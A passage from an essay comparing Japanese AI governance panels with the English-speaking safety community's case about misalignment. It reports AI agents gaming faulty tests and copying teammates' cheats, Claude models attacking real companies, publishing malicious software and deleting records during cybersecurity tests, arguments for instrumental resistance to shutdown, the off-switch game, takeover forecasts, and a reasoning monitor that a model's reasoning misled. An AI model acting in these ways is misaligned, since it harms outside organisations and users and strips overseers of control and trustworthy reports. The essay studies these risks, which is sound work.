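Nishigata is an obvious person to ask, since he took part in both the scoping and the drafting, but he should not be the only one. The World Privacy Forum, an American research group with no stake in Japan's reputation, had a delegate in AIGO and at the committee's meetings, according to its *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (2019). The group also described the recommendation as the product of more than two years' work, which puts the start in early 2017 or before, well before AIGO.

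Japan's influence on the wording is so far unproven and probably modest. Its members took part in the drafting, so they probably changed something, but no distinctive phrase or idea in the 2019 text can be traced to Japan more convincingly than to another source.

### Calls for human control in 2023 and 2024

Governments have also taken up human control outside the OECD. In October 2023, China called for AI to remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative. This was two weeks before the British summit whose discussions the OECD cited for its new clause. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

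Both statements resemble the principle that Sanae Takaichi handed out in 2016, but this does not show that the idea came from Japan, because the Asilomar principles also included human control and the European experts had asked for it too. China's statement covered AI in general, while the two presidents' statement covered a single military decision. Keeping that decision under human control does not by itself give a leader a way to stop an AI system that misbehaves elsewhere.

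## The English-speaking safety community's case about misalignment

In the same years, a loose group of researchers, mostly in the United States and Britain, studied why an AI system might misbehave and whether it would let anyone stop it. They worried mainly about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. A misaligned system can do harm without an attacker or a broken part, by doing what its makers told it to do when they told it the wrong thing.

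### The founding texts, 2014 to 2017

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership, and the networking panel cited it for its methods of limiting an AI's abilities. Bostrom held that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine need not have humane aims. In his best-known example, somebody tells such a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

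In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on safe and beneficial AI. More than 8,000 people signed it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gave examples of the research the letter supported. Several are close to the Japanese panels' subjects, such as liability for self-driving cars, trust between networked AI systems, and the handover from an automated car to its driver. The paper divided the engineering research into verification, validity, security and control, which concerned whether people could correct a system once it was running.

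They made a cautious case for looking further ahead. AI that surpassed people at most intellectual tasks might be a long way off, but they thought few researchers would confidently call the chance of developing it negligible. They recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. They argued that even a modest chance justified some research, just as the chance of a fire justifies home insurance.

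In June 2016, the month of the networking panel's final report, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned to the machine learning of the day. They thought that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative. Their subject was accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind and the system produces harmful results that nobody expected. They described five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

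- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean.
- Reward hacking: it finds a way to score well without doing the job.
- Oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but people can check its choices only occasionally.
- Exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- New surroundings: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

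Before the Asilomar conference of January 2017, the Future of Life Institute surveyed the participants and drew up a list of principles from their answers. It kept a principle only if 90 per cent of the scientists agreed to it, according to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*. The final list of 23, reprinted in Principus' *Asilomar Principles* (2019), begins with the goal of creating "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Under another principle, designers should make sure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous AI align with human values. A 90 per cent threshold favours statements too general to provoke objections, and the list includes no test for alignment, just as the Japanese guidelines included none for control.

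### Universities, companies and donors

Members of this group met at conferences, signed the same letters and worked at a few linked institutes. No ministry convened them, and they had no terms of reference or official secretariat. Jaan Tallinn helped to found both the Cambridge centre CSER and the institute that ran the Asilomar conference. CSER (2017) reported that all three of its founders had given talks or sat on panels at Asilomar, and it described Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, as a sister organisation. Agreement among these bodies, like agreement among the Japanese panels, is therefore weak evidence that they reached their views independently.

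Much of the money was private. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in 2015. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues acknowledged support in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) from that institute and from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They also had public money from the US National Science Foundation. A follow-up paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), grew out of a workshop in a series supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and the Australian Research Council partly funded it.

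Companies paid some of the researchers. In 2016 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and two of his co-authors worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, and another worked at OpenAI, then six months old. They could test their ideas on the kind of system they worried about, whereas the Japanese panels depended on officials and companies to act. But the arrangement also created a bias, because researchers who trained machines by reward had reason to look for risk in rewards, just as a telecommunications ministry had reason to look for it in networks.

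### The argument in four steps

1. A system optimises a stated objective. Engineers give it a score, such as points in a game, and it searches for the actions that score most.
2. The objective leaves out things people care about. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. Engineers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they cannot list everything the robot might damage.
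3. A more capable system exploits the gap. A weak system may never find a loophole in its objective. Amodei and colleagues suggested that this was why the problem had received so little study, and why it would matter more later.
4. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to avoid being stopped, because it cannot finish the job once somebody has switched it off.

Some critics objected to the fourth step, arguing, much as Yutaka Matsuo had in Japan, that an AI would have no reason to resist unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself. But the researcher Stephen Omohundro had already argued in 2008 that self-preservation can be a means to an end. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a robot indifferent to its own survival must avoid being switched off if that would prevent it from reaching its goal.

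This argument applies only to a machine that plans ahead and can predict that people may switch it off, so its force depends on what kind of AI people build. Few systems met both conditions in 2016. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages without any model of its own future.

### A vacuum cleaner that makes its own mess

Russell and colleagues took a simple example of a gamed reward from a textbook. Engineers tell a robot vacuum cleaner, which can also empty its own container, to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot gets the best score by repeatedly collecting the dirt, dumping it on the floor and collecting it again, and it does this without malfunctioning.

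Rewarding a clean floor instead creates another loophole, because the robot can judge the floor only through its sensors. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such a robot might disable its own vision so that it found no messes, or cover them with something it could not see through. Each repair closes one loophole, but the designer still has to foresee the next. Even when engineers can prove that a program meets a written requirement, they cannot prove that the requirement is the right one, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

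A general rule against side effects has similar problems. If engineers penalise every change to the robot's surroundings, the robot has a reason to prevent changes made by people, and even natural ones. If they instead compare its effects with those of doing nothing, they have to define "doing nothing" for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.

### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

In a radio talk in 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep intelligent machines subservient. This works only if the machine is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would not mind being switched off. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off, and an owner would want it to do neither.

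Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a positive reason for a robot to leave its off switch alone. They described a game between a human and a robot that aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. The robot moves first. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or press the off switch.

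Suppose the robot estimates that its action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. The average values of its three options are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting for a human who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows a good action and stops a bad one.

The robot does best by waiting, even if it has no built-in tendency to obey, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

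If the human errs with probability e, they will block some good actions and allow some bad ones. The value of waiting is then 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. Waiting is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the human is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

The robot's confidence also matters. The table keeps the same payoffs and changes only its estimate of the chance that the action is good.

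| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

With these payoffs, the robot should wait for the human's decision only if the chance of human error is no higher than the robot's own estimate of the chance that the action is bad. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if the human might be wrong.

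Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general rule, on the assumption that the robot's beliefs about the value of its action follow a bell curve:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here Δ is the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty (σ²) and with how closely the human's decisions follow the real value of the action (E[π′]). The second term is the loss from being overruled at random, which is the size of the action's expected value (|μ|) multiplied by the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess (Pr(C)). The later *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* covers any pattern of belief and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

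Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a robot should not always defer to humans. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. Designers also cannot solve the problem of oversight by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be poor at choosing what to propose. The researchers found that this loss of usefulness grew sharper as the robot had more actions to choose from, so oversight may be hardest to secure in the most versatile systems.

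### The assumptions behind the game

The result generously assumes that the robot already aims at the human's good. A vacuum cleaner that maximises dirt collected has no such aim, so the switch is only an obstacle to collecting more dirt. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that even a robot that tries to learn human goals may lose its reason to accept shutdown if its programmers misdescribe what those goals could be.

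In the game, the human is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot that knows more than the person it is helping may sometimes avoid shutdown, even if that person is perfectly rational. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise AI that knows more than they do.

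The game is therefore more useful for explaining the problem than for solving it. Control depends on what a system aims to maximise and how certain it is, as well as on a switch. An inspector who presses the switch and sees the robot stop has confirmed that the wiring works, but a more capable or more confident robot might interfere with that wiring.

### Research on fairness and rights

English-language work on fairness and rights was separate from this community. People who studied biased lending or policing software had their own workshop series from 2014 and annual conference from 2018. But the subjects overlapped. Russell and colleagues included privacy among their research priorities and warned that the losses from automation might fall unequally by race, class and gender. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on fairness and privacy but treated accidents as "another class of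 problem".

They define an accident as a result that the designer did not want, so that division leaves out harm from a system that works as intended. A bank may get exactly the lending program it wanted and still treat some applicants unjustly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases to look for aspects that the original scheme does not adequately address.

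The fields did not become much closer. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes factions that sometimes attack each other in public but more often promote their own view of AI without acknowledging any other. Misalignment was thus only one of the things English-speaking critics feared. The Japanese panels' concerns about profiling and discrimination had more in common with fairness research than with work on misalignment.

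### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors in 2016, later led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. He joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so his alarm is harder to dismiss than that of someone who had always expected disaster.

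In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) applied the old argument about misalignment to current training methods. He argued that because companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, agents could come to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done, in pursuit of goals that were merely correlated with reward during training. He thought recent incidents had shown that the danger was more than theoretical. He also expected there to be much less time to deal with it than the community had assumed in 2016. Once AI could do all AI research by itself, he wrote, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years or so.

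On 9 November Christiano gave the first of three public lectures in Toronto, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* lists the insurance company Manulife as the main sponsor, which suggests that support for the subject had spread well beyond its original donors. Wells's *Driverless* (2026) reports that Christiano began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

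In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. In Toronto he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip", but only if development continued as fast as possible. A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the one-year risk closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. The one-year figures suggest he had become more worried in two months, though he had described the September numbers as subjective beliefs and had no model that could produce precise estimates.

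According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), both speakers in Toronto saw RLHF as a temporary remedy. Hinton said that getting a system to produce answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended. Christiano told Patel that better grading and fixes for gamed rewards would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

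Testing is also less reassuring than it was for the cleaning robot. Christiano warned that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026). He recommended slowing down immediately, by which he meant not training bigger and smarter models until companies and governments had better ways to slow down later.

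### Resilience as a rival priority

On 10 November, the day after the first lecture, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation, STABL. They called AI a transformative technology and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they thought the pace of social change would depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities.

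They described alignment as "only one part" of the defences against AI risk and wanted resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central. They expected highly capable models to remain widely available, so they looked for protections that would not depend on every model being aligned. They also criticised some of the industry's strongest opponents for sharing its executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and for concentrating on slowing AI down as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, had argued against treating AI as something like a separate species.

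Their evidence bears directly on Christiano's forecast for the full automation of AI development, which ranged from several months to several years. They tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They saw a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. If that gap lasts, AI will take longer to automate its own development. But these were first results, and they planned to repeat the tests with improved models.

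Both sides accept that alignment matters, and they disagree mostly about how much time people will have to notice a problem and respond. Kapoor and colleagues gave the example of a bottleneck in medicine, where a new drug still has to go through clinical trials however quickly AI discovers it. Such bottlenecks slow down people who follow the rules, but a misaligned system might not wait for permission. It would still need computers, money or human help, and Christiano expected that it could recruit human allies.

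Resilience could make all of these harder to obtain, so it is useful against a misaligned system as well as a malicious person. It protects much less once people can no longer overrule the system, because someone must still be able to repair the damage.

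## Where the two accounts of AI risk part

The Japanese panels and the English-speaking safety community disagreed less than their examples suggest. The panels wrote about robot dogs and blocked traffic, while the researchers wrote about paperclips and vacuum cleaners. Both groups thought AI might one day far exceed human intelligence, and both wanted people to stay in control of it. In the opening pages of its interim report, the networking panel said it hoped that people living thirty years later, when some expected the singularity, would look back on its work and value it.

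Both groups also considered present and future risks. The best-known paper on misalignment from 2016 is about a robot that cleans offices, and the networking panel set half of its scenarios at the stage where AI works alone. Both groups wrote principles and asked for technical research, though in different proportions.

The two accounts disagree about where danger begins, whether designing a system gives people control over it, which harms should take priority, and whether principles or research would do more to prevent them. Experiments and incidents in 2026 have produced new evidence on these points.

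### Connections and learned goals

The panels looked for danger in attacks, faults and the links between machines, while researchers on misalignment looked for it in the goals a single system had learned. The two groups also tended to picture different kinds of AI. According to the interim report, one member of the networking panel thought a network of AI systems might be more efficient than a single "monster AI". Nick Bostrom had in mind something much closer to a single, very capable system.

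Companies now run AI agents in groups, so researchers can test whether a fault in one spreads to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

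In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check usually labelled each entry "accepted" or "rejected". Because the check relied on the faulty test, it accepted cheats and rejected honest work.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, in the first round | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
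| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a large network | 44% |
| No cheating neighbour in a large network | 2% |

The last two rows come from 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds.

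The gap between 44 and 2 per cent does not by itself prove that agents copied their neighbours, because Vaid assigned cheating neighbours at random only to the agents next to the planted one. The smaller experiments are better evidence of cause, since they changed one feature of the record at a time. The spread of cheating also depended on the task, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule when Vaid gave networks a second problem. About four-fifths of the agents in the whole study ran on one OpenAI model, and all of them worked on programming problems.

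These results support the panels on an important point. The same model, with no change to its training, behaved very differently alone and in a group, so a developer who tested it alone would have missed the problem. But the behaviour that spread was a way of gaming a score, which is the kind of behaviour that misalignment researchers had described, and it needed no attacker or broken link to spread.

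The first cheats didn't depend on the presence of other agents either. Vaid traced most of them to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Training mattered too, because one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

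Some safety researchers had already turned to networks. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail:

- Miscoordination: systems with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict: systems with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion: systems cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

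The Japanese panels gave an example of each: self-driving cars that magnify one another's errors, systems with opposed purposes on one network, and pricing programs that raise prices together. Hammond and colleagues add that small changes in the links between systems can greatly change how the whole group behaves, and that many copies of one model may fail in the same way at once.

They argue that alignment is not enough to prevent these failures. Two agents may serve their users faithfully and still clash because the users want different things. An error that does little harm in one system may grow as other systems act on it. A group of agents may also acquire goals that none of its members has. The panel's last scenario, in which abandoned robots band together, is a more concrete version of this idea.

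The contributors came from institutions including Oxford, Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the correction came from within the safety community. They attributed the earlier neglect to the rarity of such groups and the many unsolved problems with single systems. They mostly classified and illustrated the risks, and called for new ways to find out how likely and severe each one is.

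### Whether designers control what they design

The networking panel had answered people's fears by saying that humans still design AI. Misalignment researchers reply that engineers design the training, and that the resulting behaviour may surprise them. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a detailed assessment of one such case.

The assessment concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another model attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's,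 copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

In July, Anthropic had described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. Anthropic took this as evidence of what they believed, but later decided that doing so was a mistake.

Its investigators reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not behave much differently. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs without the earlier steps, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

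Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, though their behaviour differed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised an attack. A third model, used only for Anthropic's research, stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real, but usually continued when investigators reran the episode.

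The incidents are evidence against the panel's reply. Anthropic designed, trained and tested these models, but its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The biased reasoning did not become more common over the course of training runs, so nobody has shown that reward produced it.

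Designers still have some influence. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on a real network.

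In 2015 Yutaka Matsuo argued that people supply the goals and AI supplies the means. This fits the incidents surprisingly well, since Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the task. But the harm came from the means they chose, so Matsuo's argument offers little comfort even if it is correct.

### One case under two schemes

The panels' ten types of risk offer one way to classify the incidents. Seven of them fit at least in part.

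| Type of risk | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Someone's systems suffered a break-in | The panel was thinking of attacks on AI, and here the AI attacked |
| Network faults | A connection that nobody intended made the harm possible | Each model acted alone, not in a mixture of AI systems |
| Opacity | A model's written reasoning was a poor guide to why it acted | The panel expected obscure algorithms, not plausible explanations |
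| Loss of control | Anthropic found out about the attacks only afterwards | It found no attempt to evade oversight |
| Accidents | The testers did not intend the harm | The panel's examples were cars and robots |
| Crime | The acts resemble computer crime | No criminal was using the AI |
| Privacy | A model copied user data | It was not drawing conclusions about anyone |

The other three types (consumers, dignity and autonomy, and democracy) have no clear match. The scheme is good at drawing attention to the faulty connection and to the people and organisations harmed. It would lead an official to ask who should inform the victims and whether the company or its testing partner was responsible. The networking panel had foreseen part of this difficulty. One of its tasks in April 2016 was to reconsider the law on responsibility, including criminal law, for acts that follow from an AI's own judgement.

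However, none of the ten types describes what the models did. They had strong evidence that they were attacking real systems, and in several runs they continued, although nobody had hijacked them and they had not broken down.

The misalignment argument covers this much better, and its first three steps fit closely. The models' objective was to retrieve the secret. Their instructions left out something important, which was what systems were off limits. A weaker model might never have found a way to attack outsiders, but these models were capable enough to exploit the gap.

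The fourth step, that a system will have reason to avoid being stopped, does not fit the incidents, because some of the models tried to end the task themselves. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A working way to quit might have prevented some of the harm.

The misalignment argument also omits the circumstances of the incidents. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, as is standard in such tests. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August. The argument does not address what a company owes outsiders between an incident and its discovery.

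Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as it intended. In the simulated version, with the connection open, the choice of model still made a large difference. An inspector who used only the panels' risk types might close the connection and approve the same model, while one who considered only misalignment might retrain the model and leave the connection open.

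### Rights or catastrophe first

Six of the panels' ten types of risk concern people's rights and interests, and the panels kept dignity and autonomy among their ideals throughout. Researchers on misalignment gave more attention to irreversible harm. This disagreement is partly about values, because people can agree on the chance of a catastrophe and still differ over how much present harm they would accept to reduce it.

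The 2026 incidents can support either priority. The damage so far has fallen on particular organisations and on users whose data a model had copied, the kind of harm the panels emphasised. But the behaviour behind it, a capable system ignoring signs of harm to finish a task, is what worries people who fear catastrophe. The four incidents do not show whether that behaviour would become catastrophic, because that depends on how much such systems can do in future.

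Sometimes the same precaution serves both priorities. Hammond and colleagues expect groups of agents to worsen bias and losses of privacy and make it harder to hold anyone accountable, as well as to create dangerous abilities. A record of what each agent did would help a regulator with all of these problems.

The priorities conflict when protection against catastrophe requires surveillance. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including tests and training runs, for further incidents and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out. This was reasonable for a company examining its own experiments. A similar search of customers' conversations might catch a dangerous agent, but it would also expose much private information. Someone who puts rights first would want strong reasons before allowing it. Hammond and colleagues list privacy-preserving monitoring as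 a research topic, which might reduce the conflict but would not remove it.

### Principles or research

The networking panel expected that a shared list of principles would make AI development smoother and help society accept the results. Its June report proposed writing an explanation of each principle so that together they could serve as an international guideline. Researchers on misalignment, by contrast, worked mostly on methods to make a system behave as intended.

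In Vaid's experiments, every agent had a written rule against cheating and an honest alternative, yet most agents that saw a cheat that had been accepted broke the rule. This shows that writing a principle into an agent's instructions is not enough to put it into practice. It is not evidence that principles fail to influence human developers, whom the panels were addressing.

Other measures worked better, though not completely. When an honest agent warned the team's chat about an unlabelled cheat, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent still cheated despite a warning. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings arrive before work is accepted. A ministry might recommend similar rules for running a team,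 but it took experiments to find out which ones helped.

Anthropic's experience shows a similar gap in the 2017 Japanese guidelines, which asked developers to try to check a system's controllability in advance. Anthropic tested extensively, but had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. A company could follow the guideline conscientiously and still miss problems that appear only in situations it had not thought to test.

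The 2017 guidelines also allowed a trustworthy AI to supervise another system. Anthropic tested several automatic monitors on the records of the incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that checked a model's reasoning after the event for sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. Before relying on AI supervision, a regulator would need technical research on which monitors a model can mislead.

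One weakness of research is that nobody has to use the results. After the incidents, Anthropic set requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models, and began a regular process for publishing what it learns about their behaviour. It also supports a coordinated and verifiable way to pace the development of advanced AI. All of these depend on agreements between organisations.

The two approaches are most similar on testing. One opinion in the June 2016 report was that AI suppliers should work across companies and countries to test how their systems behave together on a network. Nearly nine years later, Hammond and colleagues criticized companies for developing and testing AI systems in isolation. Joint tests need engineers to design them and an agreement that makes rival companies take part.

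### People and citations that linked the groups

The panels knew of the other account when they developed their own. Two researchers on the ministry's December 2017 membership list worked on general-purpose AI. Hiroshi Yamakawa headed the AI laboratory of Dwango, the internet company whose chairman had told the 2015 study group that the singularity would not come. Koichi Takahashi led a team at RIKEN, a national research institute. Both helped to lead the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that aimed to build general AI modelled on the brain.

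The networking panel's footnotes show Takahashi's influence. The panel cited his presentation on open AI platforms when it proposed that AI should be able to explain itself and withstand attacks, and that developers should look for ways to record its behaviour. It also cited the presentation in support of promoting open AI internationally. Takahashi, a specialist in general AI, thus contributed mostly to the panel's work on transparency, security and openness. The interim report also lists discussions at study groups on general AI and whole brain architecture among its sources on AI's effects on society.

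The panel used English-language safety research selectively. Under the principle of controllability, it cited only pages 129 to 143 of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom explains in the preceding chapters why a very intelligent system might have dangerous goals. The principle therefore includes some of his remedies without the argument that makes them seem urgent.

The panel cited the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research priorities under transparency, controllability and security. Its June report cited them again, this time to support measuring well-being by more than GDP, and noted that the White House would co-host a workshop on AI safety and control in Pittsburgh eight days later. So the panel was following the American debate, though it finished its report too early to learn from the workshop.

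The two groups had a chance to discuss risk in person at the Tokyo forum of March 2017, where the ministry had put Jaan Tallinn and Osamu Sudo on the same panel. In its slides of December 2017, the ministry listed the forum as a step towards that year's report and summarised controllability as advance checks and supervision. The slides omit motives and reward functions, both of which the government panel had listed in 2016. Slides leave out detail, so the conference may not have dropped the subject, but nothing in them suggests that the forum had made it more important.

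### Institution, profession, language and culture

Culture is the weakest explanation for the difference. The networking panel compared the future AI network to a butler and a friend, which fits the common claim that Japanese people readily accept machines as companions, but it opened the same report with the fear that AI would rule over humanity. A cultural explanation would also have to account for disagreements within each country. Members of the 2015 study group disagreed about the singularity, and among English-language writers, Paul Christiano disagrees about takeover with the critics who prefer resilience.

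The evidence for language as an explanation is slightly stronger. The panel could clearly read English, since it cited Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute in the original, though it used a Japanese translation of Murray Shanahan's book. Ideas may have travelled less easily from Japanese into English. Japan's one-page English handout at Takamatsu listed the eight principles but not the scenarios behind them, so a foreign researcher who saw only the handout would have learned little about the panel's theory of networks.

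Vocabulary may have mattered too. The panel's word for AI systems getting out of control was *bōsō*, which Japanese speakers also use for runaway vehicles. It suggests a machine that has broken loose, whereas a misaligned system may be working smoothly towards the wrong goal. But the English word "runaway" has the same associations, and English speakers still thought about goals.

Some of the panels' methods came from the legal profession. In October 2015 Fumio Shimpo, a legal scholar at Keio University, proposed eight principles of robot law modelled on the OECD's eight privacy principles. The networking panel cited this proposal under five of its eight principles, including controllability. The panel also distinguished predictable risks from uncertain ones, with a footnote on German administrative law, which separates dangers, risks and the residual risk that people must accept. Lawyers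 are used to asking whose interests have suffered and who is responsible, and the panel's types of risk suit those questions.

But technical training alone did not lead people to concentrate on learned goals. Roughly a dozen of the 39 ordinary members of the network society conference in December 2017 were engineers or computer scientists, about as many as were business leaders and more than were lawyers. In June 2016 the ethics committee of Japan's AI society, a body of researchers, proposed a ten-item code on matters such as fairness, obeying the law and accountability.

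The evidence best supports an institutional explanation for the difference between the two accounts. The communications ministry was responsible for networks, and its work focused on links between AI systems. The Cabinet Office's advisory board worked in the same country and language at nearly the same time and could draw on the ministry's work, yet it organised its study around practical uses of AI. The safety researchers' ties to companies that trained AI by reward fit the same pattern.

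Institutions explain only part of the disagreement. AI safety researchers later began to study networks of AI systems without encouragement from a telecommunications ministry, as companies started deploying agents that interact. In 2016 neither group had many such systems to study, and some of their disagreement may have come from having to guess about them.
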